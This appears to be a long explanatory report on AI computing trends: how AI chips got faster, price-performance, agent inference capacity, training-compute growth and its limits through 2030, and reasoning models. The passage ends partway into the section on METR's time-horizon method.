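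Four years later, the same forecaster thought the evidence favoured those who said Moore's law was in trouble, and regretted not seeing how much the SRAM stall would matter. Ordinary DRAM had done better than expected, with density still doubling about once a decade, while little more had been heard about most of the proposed replacements. The forecaster had given too much weight to the number of possible solutions, because new nanotechnologies rarely succeed. That is also a reason to discount Kurzweil's list of at least twenty candidates to replace the flat silicon chip.

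AI chips had still improved so quickly in those four years, partly through specialised circuits, that the forecaster could no longer tell how much transistor density had contributed.

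## How AI chips kept getting faster

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, made its chips about a thousand times faster on neural networks between 2012 and 2022, while conventional processors were improving more and more slowly. Its engineers could do this because they were designing for one kind of arithmetic, and because neural networks still work when that arithmetic is much less exact.

### Why neural networks suit parallel chips

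Running a neural network is mostly matrix multiplication. To calculate one output of a layer, the chip multiplies each input by a weight, a number set during training, and adds up the results. A layer with 10,000 outputs needs 10,000 of these sums. None depends on the others, so a chip with enough arithmetic units can do them all at once. In terms of Amdahl's law, almost none of the work within a layer is serial.

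GPUs already had many simple arithmetic units, because a computer can calculate the pixels of an image separately. Google went further and built the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) for neural networks alone. According to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, the first version ran trained networks with 29 times the throughput and 80 times the energy efficiency of a conventional processor.

In 2017, Nvidia added matrix units, which it calls tensor cores, to its GPUs. An ordinary instruction makes a chip do one multiplication and one addition, and fetching and decoding the instruction can take more energy than the arithmetic. A matrix unit multiplies two small blocks of numbers with a single instruction. Multiplying two 4×4 blocks takes 64 multiplications, so the energy used to fetch and decode the instruction is spread over 64 multiplications instead of one.

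Lower precision means storing each number in fewer bits. Neural networks tolerate the rounding because each output is a sum of many products, and small errors tend to cancel out. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed.

With sparsity, a chip saves work by skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, can skip half of the multiplications by a model's weights if developers first set two of every four weights to zero.

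High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips placed right next to the processor. AI chips need it because they can calculate much faster than they can fetch data. According to slides by Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, the H100 chip of 2022 can do 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second but read only 3 trillion bytes a second from memory. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it must therefore do about 670 operations for each byte it reads. When a language model writes an answer for one user, each weight is used in only two operations per token (a word or piece of a word). At one byte per weight, the chip would use about 0.3% of its arithmetic speed. Operators avoid most of this waste by serving many users at once, so that each weight read from memory is used for all of them.

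Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory stacks on a shared base. It also lets designers combine several pieces of silicon when one piece can't get any larger. Nvidia's Blackwell chips of 2024 contain two such pieces, and Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, will have four.

### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

In a 2023 keynote at Hot Chips, an engineering conference, Bill Dally plotted the speed of Nvidia's chips over about ten years. The K20X did 3.94 trillion operations a second and the H100 did 4,000 trillion, or about 1,000 times as many. Speed had therefore doubled about once a year. Dally called the trend Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

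Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), the slides for the talk, splits the gain into factors. The sparsity figure comes from WhatPSU's *The Chief Scientist of NVIDIA restates Huang's Law*, a summary of Nvidia's account.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of growth (log scale) | Can it repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats, from 32 bits to 8 | 16× | 40% | At most three more halvings after 8 bits |
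| Complex instructions, such as matrix multiplication | 12.5× | 37% | Only slightly, once overhead is small |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 to 5 nanometres | 2.5× | 13% | Yes, but slowly |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | Only if models work with even fewer weights |

The factors multiply to exactly 1,000. Nvidia sells these chips, and Dally chose a metric that makes their progress look especially fast. His K20X figure counts 32-bit operations, while his H100 figure counts 8-bit operations, including those the chip skips because of sparsity. On Dally's other slides, the H100 does 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 trillion operations a second, depending on the number format and whether sparsity is on.

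One way to correct for this is to multiply each chip's speed by the number of bits in its numbers and leave out the skipped operations. The gain then falls to about 127×, or 1.6× a year. Epoch AI also estimates that the performance of a single AI chip has grown about 1.6× a year since 2015. The headline figure is still meaningful to a customer whose model works as well with 8-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones, but only some of the growth it measures can continue.

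Dally told the engineers that "the biggest gain we got was from better number representation" (StatNano, 2023). Epoch AI's rule of thumb would give only a 4× gain for going from 32 bits to 8, a quarter of Nvidia's figure. The difference may come from the multiplier circuits. To multiply two n-bit numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so its size grows roughly with n². Numbers a quarter as long therefore need about a sixteenth of the circuitry, but still need a quarter of the memory.

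Dally's 2.5× for manufacturing looks low, because at the 33-month doubling that Burg and Ausubel measured, transistor density alone would have risen about 12-fold in ten years. His figure probably doesn't count the extra transistors, which gave designers room for more arithmetic units. Some of the growth credited to complex instructions must also have depended on smaller transistors.

### How much of the gain can repeat

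Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, to 16, 8 and then 4. Dally's chart covers the first two. Nvidia's chips have been able to use 4-bit whole numbers since 2018, and Blackwell added a 4-bit floating-point format. Two more halvings would reduce each number to a single bit, which can represent only two values. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below today's 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

Complex instructions also have diminishing returns. If each arithmetic operation uses energy a, each instruction adds overhead h, and one instruction triggers n operations, then:

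energy per operation = a + h/n

Suppose the overhead is 20 times the energy of the arithmetic. Raising n from 1 to 64 makes each operation 16 times as efficient. Raising n further can improve efficiency by at most another factor of 1.3, because the arithmetic itself now uses most of the energy.

Sparsity could double speed again if developers set three quarters of the weights to zero, but removing more weights makes it harder to keep a model accurate. Manufacturing can keep improving for longer. If it kept making chips 2.5× faster each decade and nothing else improved, speed would double only every seven and a half years.

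These limits suggest that a forecaster in 2023 should have expected Huang's law to slow down soon, since about 87% of the past growth had come from sources that could add little more. It didn't slow down right away. In a lecture summarised in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally put the total gain at 5,000× over 12 years, a further fivefold gain in about two years. His total now included gains from 4-bit numbers and from packages with several pieces of silicon.

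Under Epoch AI's rule, going from 8 bits to 4 should double the speed, and using two pieces of silicon should double it again, for a combined factor of four. That leaves about 1.25× for everything else. The step from 8 bits to 4 can't be repeated. Designers can keep adding silicon, as in Rubin Ultra, but each extra piece costs money and uses power, so customers may get much less improvement per dollar than per chip.

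WhatPSU reports that in 2023 Dally still expected further gains from simpler number formats, more sparsity, and better memory and communication. Memory and communication have become especially important because much of the work of running AI models now depends on moving data.

### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI has estimated the price-performance of AI chips from the sales and prices of 24 models. For each quarter, it divides the total performance of the chips sold by the total spent on them. It measures performance in bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits, so doubling a chip's speed by halving its precision doesn't raise its measured performance.

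The price-performance of AI chips grew 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, after inflation. At this rate it doubles every 1.7 years, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 2.3 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave this figure in November 2026. Headline speeds had been doubling every year, but each new chip also cost more. Nvidia's GB300, for example, has about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016 at 5.5 times the price, so it delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar.

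Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips took over most new spending. A forecaster who extended the trend from the first 18 months would have expected a gain of about 9% by the end of 2025. Extending the faster growth of the next 18 months would probably overestimate future gains, because buyers can switch to Blackwell only once.

The trend is slower over a longer period. Epoch AI reports that price-performance has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. At that rate it would grow 16-fold in ten years, compared with about 59-fold at the recent rate. The recent estimate is based on only three years of data and one large change of chip generation, so it is a weak basis for a ten-year forecast.

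Price-performance can also rise without any improvement in technology. According to Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in late 2025. This is partly because Google pays close to the cost of production for its own chips, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large profit margin. If more companies designed their own chips, or competition forced Nvidia to cut prices, average price-performance would rise even if the chips were no better.

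Energy efficiency has also improved more slowly than headline speed. Nvidia's 2024 B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as its 2020 A100, a doubling every two and a half years. Koomey found almost the same pace for computers in general after voltage stopped falling.

### Capacity to run AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps and uses tools. Each step adds to the text the model has to take into account. In a set of agent tasks that Nvidia (2026) describes, the median length of this text grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th.

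Agents therefore depend heavily on memory. The system saves its intermediate results for the earlier text in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the text again. SemiAnalysis explains that this cache fills up high-bandwidth memory and that the system often has to move it between chips or into slower storage.

Arithmetic speed alone is a poor guide to how many agents a chip can run. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents the Inference Performance Index, which rates chips for inference, or running trained models, based on their arithmetic, memory and communication with other chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) combines the index with chip sales data to estimate that the world's capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic rose 2.6-fold.

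Dividing one figure by the other gives 1.8, the gain in agent capacity for each unit of arithmetic capacity. On a logarithmic scale, about 63% of the growth came from more arithmetic capacity, through both more chips and faster ones. The other 37% came from chips that were better suited to agents. If that second source of growth stopped, the doubling time would rise from about five and a half months to nearly nine.

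Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains why memory matters so much. A chip answers a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes all the input tokens together, and arithmetic speed is the limit. In decode, it produces output tokens one at a time and must read the model's weights and the KV cache again for each one, so memory bandwidth is the limit. Since a system can calculate and move data at the same time, the slower of the two determines how long each stage takes.

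For a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, a large open model, Epoch AI estimated both times before allowing for practical inefficiencies. If B users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, then:

time in milliseconds ≈ the larger of 1.5 × B (arithmetic) and 869 + 0.5 × B (moving data)

With 100 users, arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and moving data takes 919. Doubling the memory bandwidth would halve the total time, but doubling the arithmetic speed would not change it. With 2,000 users, arithmetic takes 3,000 milliseconds and moving data takes 1,869, so only faster arithmetic would help. The two times are equal at about 869 users.

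A new chip can be much faster for some AI work and no faster for the rest. A rack of GB300 chips has 1.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic speed of a GB200 rack but the same memory bandwidth. The GB300 rack also has about 50% more memory, so it can hold more conversations at once.

Li expects growth in agent capacity to slow. One possible reason is that, in Epoch AI's earlier analysis, the world's total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1× a year and its arithmetic capacity only 3.4×. Agent capacity can grow at the faster rate while memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, but once memory has caught up, arithmetic capacity limits growth to the slower rate. A new generation of chips also raises the average quickly only until it makes up most of the stock, as happened with price-performance.

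Nvidia's latest chips could delay this slowdown. Koparkar (2026) reports in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system handles up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 system on coding tasks performed by AI agents. In November, Nvidia reported a gain of over 10× on MLPerf, an industry benchmark, when each user had to receive at least 50 tokens a second.

The speed requirement helps explain why the gain on MLPerf was so large. To meet it, the GB300 system handled only 48 conversations on 48 chips, while Vera Rubin handled 1,024 on 32. The older chips could therefore hardly spread the work of reading the weights across users. A looser requirement would probably let them serve more users and narrow the gap. Neither result means that arithmetic became 10 or 30 times as efficient in one generation.

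Other programs gain much less from AI chips. By Nvidia's breakdown, a program that needs 32-bit numbers and can't use matrix units or sparsity would have gained only 2.5× from the changes that made neural networks 1,000 times as fast, plus any gain from extra arithmetic units. For programs whose steps must also run in order, the slowdown that began in the early 2000s has continued.

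## AI training compute, from better chips to more money

From the 1950s until about 2010, the computation used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every two years, in line with Moore's law. It then began to double about every six months, because researchers had learned to train one system on many chips at once and companies had started paying for them, not because chips were improving faster. Spending accounted for about half of the growth in particle accelerators before they became too expensive, and it probably accounts for a larger share of the growth in AI training compute.

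Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For a training run on identical chips:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data.

### The 3.4-month doubling

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez measured the faster trend by estimating the training compute of 15 prominent systems, starting with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By late 2017, when AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. At the pace of Moore's law, it would have grown about sevenfold.

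When a paper gave enough detail, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations directly. Otherwise they used the formula above, usually assuming a utilisation of one third. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is small compared with 300,000-fold growth.

Two examples show where the growth in training compute came from. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two GPUs. Neural Architecture Search, a 2016 project that trained 12,800 networks to find a good design, ran on 800 GPUs for 28 days and used about 5,400 times as much compute as AlexNet. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of that increase came from more chips, 19% from longer training and only 11% from faster chips.

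OpenAI gave the same explanation for the whole trend, which was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Until 2014, few researchers had the infrastructure to train on many GPUs. For the next two years, splitting the training data among more chips brought diminishing returns. Then new methods, such as processing much larger batches of examples at once, made it useful to train on more chips.

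Amodei and Hernandez expected cost to limit the number of chips eventually. They thought that "absolute limits remain far away", because the hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. But if computing per dollar improved 1.4× a year, spending had to grow about eightfold a year to stay on their trend, and would have risen from $5 million to $1 trillion in about six years. They thought the trend could last several more years, but warned that they could not tell from past growth how long it would continue.

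### Three eras of training compute

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues assembled a much larger dataset of 123 systems for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). They divided the history of training compute into a period before deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), a deep learning era from about 2010, and a large-scale era from late 2015, in which a few companies trained models with far more compute than everyone else.

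| Trend | Systems | Doubling time (range) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, all systems | 19 | 21.3 months (17–29) | 1.5× |
| 2010–2022, regular-scale systems | 72 | 5.7 months (4–9) | 4.3× |
| 2015–2022, large-scale systems | 16 | 9.9 months (8–17) | 2.3× |

If chips kept improving after 2010 at the rate in the first row, they accounted for only about 27% of the growth in the second row. More chips, longer runs and larger budgets must have accounted for most of the rest. The change of driver produced a clear break in the growth rate, but no jump in the amount of compute. Starting the new era in 2012 instead of 2010 hardly changes the results.

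The doubling times are longer than OpenAI's mainly because the dataset runs four years further and separates the two groups of systems. With the groups combined, the dataset gives a doubling time of 3.7 months for the years OpenAI studied, so the two teams largely agree on that period. OpenAI's series ended just after DeepMind had trained its unusually expensive Go systems, which made the line steeper. Growth in the largest runs then paused. As Sevilla and colleagues report, Alex Lyzhov found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

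The split into two groups is debatable, and Sevilla and colleagues were not confident in it. They first chose the large-scale systems by intuition and found a statistical rule for the choice afterwards. They also thought the slower growth of the largest systems might be noise.

### A forecast that reached the size of the US economy

In *AI and Compute*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) asked how long the 3.4-month doubling could last. They extended the trend and estimated the cost of training runs along it from the rental price of Google's chips. On this basis, GPT-3 would have cost at least $1.65 million. A training run on the trend line would have cost $450 million by the end of 2021 and $3.5 billion by October 2022, as much as the National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory. In June 2026, a single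 run would have cost more than the annual output of the United States.

Cheaper computing hardly changes the result. If compute doubles every 3.4 months and computing per dollar doubles every 24, then:

doubling time of cost = 1 / (1/3.4 − 1/24) ≈ 4.0 months

The cost therefore passes US output in May 2027, less than a year later. Lohn and Musser also estimated that data centres received 35 million AI chips a year, and calculated that by the end of 2025 a training run on the trend line would need every chip in every data centre for three years. Even if the true supply were ten times as large, that date would be only a year later. They thought communication between chips might become an obstacle sooner, since a model spread over thousands of processors has to pass results between them constantly.

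Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might have broken already. Their own figures suggest that it had. Training GPT-3 took 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, each about 10²⁰ operations, while the trend line predicted 20,000. They wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, but their estimate of a 600,000-fold increase from 2012 to 2020 implies a doubling about every five months.

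They were right that growth would slow. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, whereas doubling every 3.4 months would mean growth of more than 11× a year. The largest training run it lists, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The table shows how much compute a forecaster would have expected by then from extending each published rate.

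| Rate extended to July 2025 | Largest run (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months, from the CSET line at the end of 2021 | 5 × 10²⁹ | About 1,000× too high |
| 5.7 months, from the top of the large-scale trend in early 2022 | 1 × 10²⁶ | About 4× too low |
| 9.9 months, from the same point | 1 × 10²⁵ | About 35× too low |

The growth rate fitted to large-scale systems predicted Grok 4's training compute less accurately than the rate fitted to ordinary systems, even though Grok 4 is a large-scale system. The large-scale rate came from sixteen data points, the earliest of them unusually high, and these were too few to estimate the slope reliably. The more elaborate description of past growth gave a worse forecast, as it did with the S-curves that Burg and Ausubel fitted to transistor density.

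Lohn and Musser were less successful in predicting what would follow. They expected AI research to turn away from "more compute" towards better algorithms and specialised applications. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later reported slower growth and what looked like weakening demand for the largest models. But training compute rose about 1,600-fold in the five years between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Lohn and Musser's guess for GPT-4's training compute was good. They put it at 450,000 petaFLOPS-days or more, about twice the usual estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

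If extrapolating a growth rate leads to an absurd cost, the rate has to fall, but that cost doesn't show how far. A fall from 11× a year to 5× still leaves very fast growth.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Epoch AI's earlier decomposition, in which runs grew 1.53× longer each year, attributed about a third of the growth in training compute to run length. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses different figures. Since 2020, the compute of the leading models has grown 4.8× a year and the length of runs about 1.4×. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes:

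4.8 / 1.4 ≈ 3.4× a year

The doubling time then rises from 5.3 months to 6.7. Over five years, training compute grows about 470-fold instead of 2,500-fold.

Epoch AI again attributes about a third of the growth to longer runs, but these factors give a share of only 21% on a logarithmic scale (ln 1.4 / ln 4.8). Runs would have to lengthen by 1.7× a year, rather than 1.4×, to account for a third. The older factors do give a third, so Epoch AI may have kept the fraction from them.

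Epoch AI also estimated this more directly by calculating how much computation each model's hardware could have done in one year. That amount grew 3.2× a year, which would mean longer runs accounted for about a quarter of the growth in training compute. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI knew the training time of only 19 of its 42 models.

Epoch AI's nine-month limit on the length of a run comes from a trade-off between training time and newer technology. If hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T that ends on a fixed date achieves:

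effective compute ∝ T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that hardware price-performance improves 1.35× a year and algorithms 3×, so g = ln(1.35 × 3) = 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If algorithms improved only 2× a year, the best length would be about 12 months. Runs reach the first limit around 2027, but Epoch AI's calculation with a one-year limit gives March 2029. Competition may also push developers to finish sooner.

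Counting chips understates the role of money, because newer chips also cost more. According to Epoch AI, the performance of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months and their purchase cost every 13. Higher spending therefore accounts for 9/13 of the growth in performance, or about 69%, and better value for money accounts for the rest. *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, in the newsletter Superintelligence, reports that the number of chips grew 1.6× a year, which accounts for only about half of the growth. Part of the gain from faster chips therefore came from paying more for each one.

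*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the study behind these figures, also attributes the growth in training compute since 2010 mainly to larger machines. By 2025, the largest machines had over 100,000 chips and cost billions of dollars.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Through GPT-4, each whole-numbered GPT model used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. OpenAI broke this pattern in August 2025 with GPT-5, which it probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, released that February.

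Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to reasoning models. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining, when they learn to predict large amounts of text, as for later training. From late 2024, developers could get much more out of later training by scoring a model's attempts at problems and reinforcing the successful ones. Epoch AI estimates that this let them cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million while later training stays at $2 million.

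OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have involved more experiments, more training problems and more time. OpenAI had reason to hurry because rival companies were releasing better coding models.

OpenAI was also short of chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that the company had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Training GPT-4 reportedly took about 25,000 older GPUs three months. Newer chips were about three times as fast, so a run 100 times as large would have needed about 800,000 of them for three months. OpenAI also needed its chips for experiments and for serving customers.

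Although this run was smaller, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's overall spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The trend depends on which models one plots. The largest training runs were still growing about 5× a year, but most of the best-performing models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Before then, the largest model had usually been among the best, so the choice had mattered less.

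In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Developers were reportedly increasing the compute used for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that starts at 1% of pretraining compute matches it in eight months, and further growth then requires a larger total budget. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic indicated in early 2025 that they could sustain this pace for only a year or two. It also noted that shortages of good training data could prevent a return to the old trend.

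OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its training run was OpenAI's largest so far, using more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first run on that many GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). The prediction therefore appears to have been correct.

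OpenAI has not published the number of operations used to train Astra, so it is less clear whether training compute has returned to its old growth rate. If 100,000 Blackwell GPUs ran for three months at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, they would have performed about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Six months with 8-bit numbers would give about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Growth of 4.8× a year from Grok 4 would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, so Astra is on the old trend only if its training compute was at the top of this range.

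Training compute is also becoming harder to define. Axios reports that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. Someone comparing Astra with GPT-4 has to decide whether to count the computation those models used.

### The supply of AI chips

The supply of chips limits training compute. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly 6×.

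Nvidia's AI chip sales surged in 2023 because demand rose after ChatGPT and Nvidia had a new generation of chips, the H100. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 57,000 of them in the first quarter of 2023 and 422,000 in the fourth, more than seven times as many. In the fourth quarter of 2024 it sold 681,000, only 1.6 times as many as a year earlier. Someone who extrapolated from 2023 would have mistaken the early growth in sales of one generation for a lasting rate.

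The latest data show signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI cannot distinguish it from noise. It may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. Other suppliers were still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of the Google TPU chips shipped by Broadcom, which helps design them, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

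Training draws on the whole stock of chips, which Epoch AI estimates grew 3.3× a year from 2022. If additions keep growing 2.5× a year, the stock's growth will slow towards that rate, because recent additions make up most of the stock. The hardware behind individual leading models has grown about 2.4× a year, so the largest training runs can keep growing at that pace without taking a larger share of the world's chips.

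If runs stop getting longer, the hardware for the largest run would have to grow 4.8× a year to keep training compute growing at that rate. Its share of the world's chips would then almost double every year. This could continue for a while, because the share is still small. Astra's 100,000 GPUs are equivalent to roughly 250,000 H100s, while Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in one quarter.

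### The case for a slowdown before 2030

Spending may reach its limit first. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and its compute spending was growing 4× a year. At that rate it would be spending over $2.5 trillion a year by late 2029, so the growth has to slow, as it did for Lohn and Musser's trend line.

The large technology companies that build most of the data centres are also running out of spare cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep expanding. Investors may fund this if AI revenue keeps growing, but their willingness to do so can change much faster than the output of a chip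 factory.

Electricity is another constraint. The world's AI chips draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's power use, according to Epoch AI. If computing capacity grows 2.5× a year while computation per watt doubles every two and a half years, power use grows about 1.9× a year. Starting from 30 gigawatts in 2026, it would reach almost 400 by 2030, most of the United States' current average use.

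Epoch AI found that shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, not processor silicon, limited chip production in 2025. More processor factories would not have helped much until suppliers of memory and packaging caught up. New factories take years to build, so Edelman and Ho expected larger clusters to arrive later than the trend implied.

These limits could all take effect late in the decade, around when training runs stop getting longer. Developers could not then easily replace one source of growth by speeding up another. This argument is better than the one from cost alone because it covers several factors that would slow together.

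Supporters of continued growth reply that none of these limits is fixed. In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI found that developers could probably overcome each of the main bottlenecks through 2030. Developers don't need all the power in one place, since Google and OpenAI have already trained models across several clusters. The leading AI companies can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025.

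Construction already under way supports this reply for the next few years. According to Epoch AI, the record for the computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by the end of 2027. Over six months, it could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, slightly more than the old trend implies for that date. The reply is weaker for 2029 and 2030, because companies have not yet paid for most of the data centres they would need.

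### A range for 2030

The table starts from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 and applies different growth rates for five years. In the middle case, hardware grows at the past rate for leading supercomputers, about 2.5× a year. In the high case, it grows at the same rate as the record for a single data centre, about 3.3× a year. The low case assumes that money, power or memory sharply limits the number of chips. Utilisation stays constant in all three.

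| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.4× a year | 1.6× a year | 1.6× a year |
| Number of chips in the largest run | 1.3× a year | 1.6× a year | 2.05× a year |
| Length of run | No growth | 1.4× a year until mid-2027, then none | Same as middle |
| Growth over five years | 20× | 210× | 740× |
| Largest run in mid-2030 (FLOP) | 1 × 10²⁸ | 1 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10²⁹ |
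| Cost of the run | $2 billion | $26 billion | $90 billion |

The cost estimates start from about $500 million for Grok 4 and assume that computing per dollar improves 1.33× a year, as it has for leading supercomputers. If training compute kept growing 4.8× a year, it would reach 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2030, at a cost of about $300 billion. As a check, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that spending on the largest training runs has grown 2.4× a year. At that rate, spending would rise from $500 million in 2025 to about $40 billion in 2030, between the middle and high cases.

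A $26 billion run would cost less than Anthropic now spends on compute in a year, but the data centres would cost much more to build. At 40% utilisation, the middle case needs the equivalent of about 12 million H100s for nine months. Epoch AI lists the largest known data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at 700,000 H100 equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion. Seventeen times that capacity would take roughly 6 gigawatts and $190 billion, after four years of improvement in efficiency and price. Developers could use the chips for other work before and after the run, so they would not have to charge the whole amount to one model.

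If the world's chip capacity grows 2.5× a year, the high case would require the largest run to use about four times its present share of that capacity. The low case would need much less capacity than companies are already building, since the Wisconsin site could perform 10²⁸ FLOP in a little over two months. For the largest run of 2030 to be that small, developers would probably have to decide, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, that their chips were more useful for something else.

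## AI capability since reasoning models arrived

Training compute measures what goes into a model, but most forecasters want to know what the model can do. On two widely used measures of capability, progress sped up in 2024, even though the training compute of most of the best models had grown little since GPT-4. Developers had found another way to improve models, by training them with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and letting them reason for longer. This change seems to have made the trend steeper, much as the switch to electronics made the cost of computing fall faster. Researchers disagree about how much of the speed-up is real and whether it extends to work that can't be checked automatically.

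### From larger models to longer reasoning

Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by pretraining larger ones on more text. In reinforcement learning, a model instead attempts a maths problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. For coding problems, the program runs tests on the finished code. Developers can repeat this on a huge scale because no person has to grade the work. However, the model has no success to learn from when it never solves a problem, and the method is hard to use when a program can't tell good work from bad.

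Models trained this way learn to write long chains of intermediate steps, in which they can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Developers can therefore use more computation for reinforcement learning, which they do once, or for longer reasoning, which adds computation every time the model answers.

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that reinforcement learning by itself gave the first reasoning models a modest improvement, and that most of their gain came from the longer reasoning it made possible. In his example, the extra training added only about 1% to the cost of making the model, but getting its best performance took chains of reasoning about 30 times as long, and about 30 times as much computation per answer. If an answer had cost one cent before, a million answers would now cost $300,000 instead of $10,000.

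Ord also used charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, to compare the gains from more reinforcement learning with the gains from more reasoning. On a maths competition, a 100-fold increase in computation for reinforcement learning raised the score only about half as much as a 100-fold increase in computation for reasoning. If scores rise with the logarithm of computation, reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold (100²) increase to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in reasoning.

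Each hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning adds more to total training compute than the last. Going from 1% to 100% of pretraining compute roughly doubles the total, and another hundredfold increase multiplies it by about 50. The early gains therefore required unusually little extra compute, and forecasters should not expect the same of later ones. However, Ord's estimate comes from one model and one kind of problem, and better methods could make reinforcement learning more efficient.

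### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To find out how hard each one is, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. The formula METR fits to them appears in Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*:

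ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so:

time horizon = 2^(α/β) minutes

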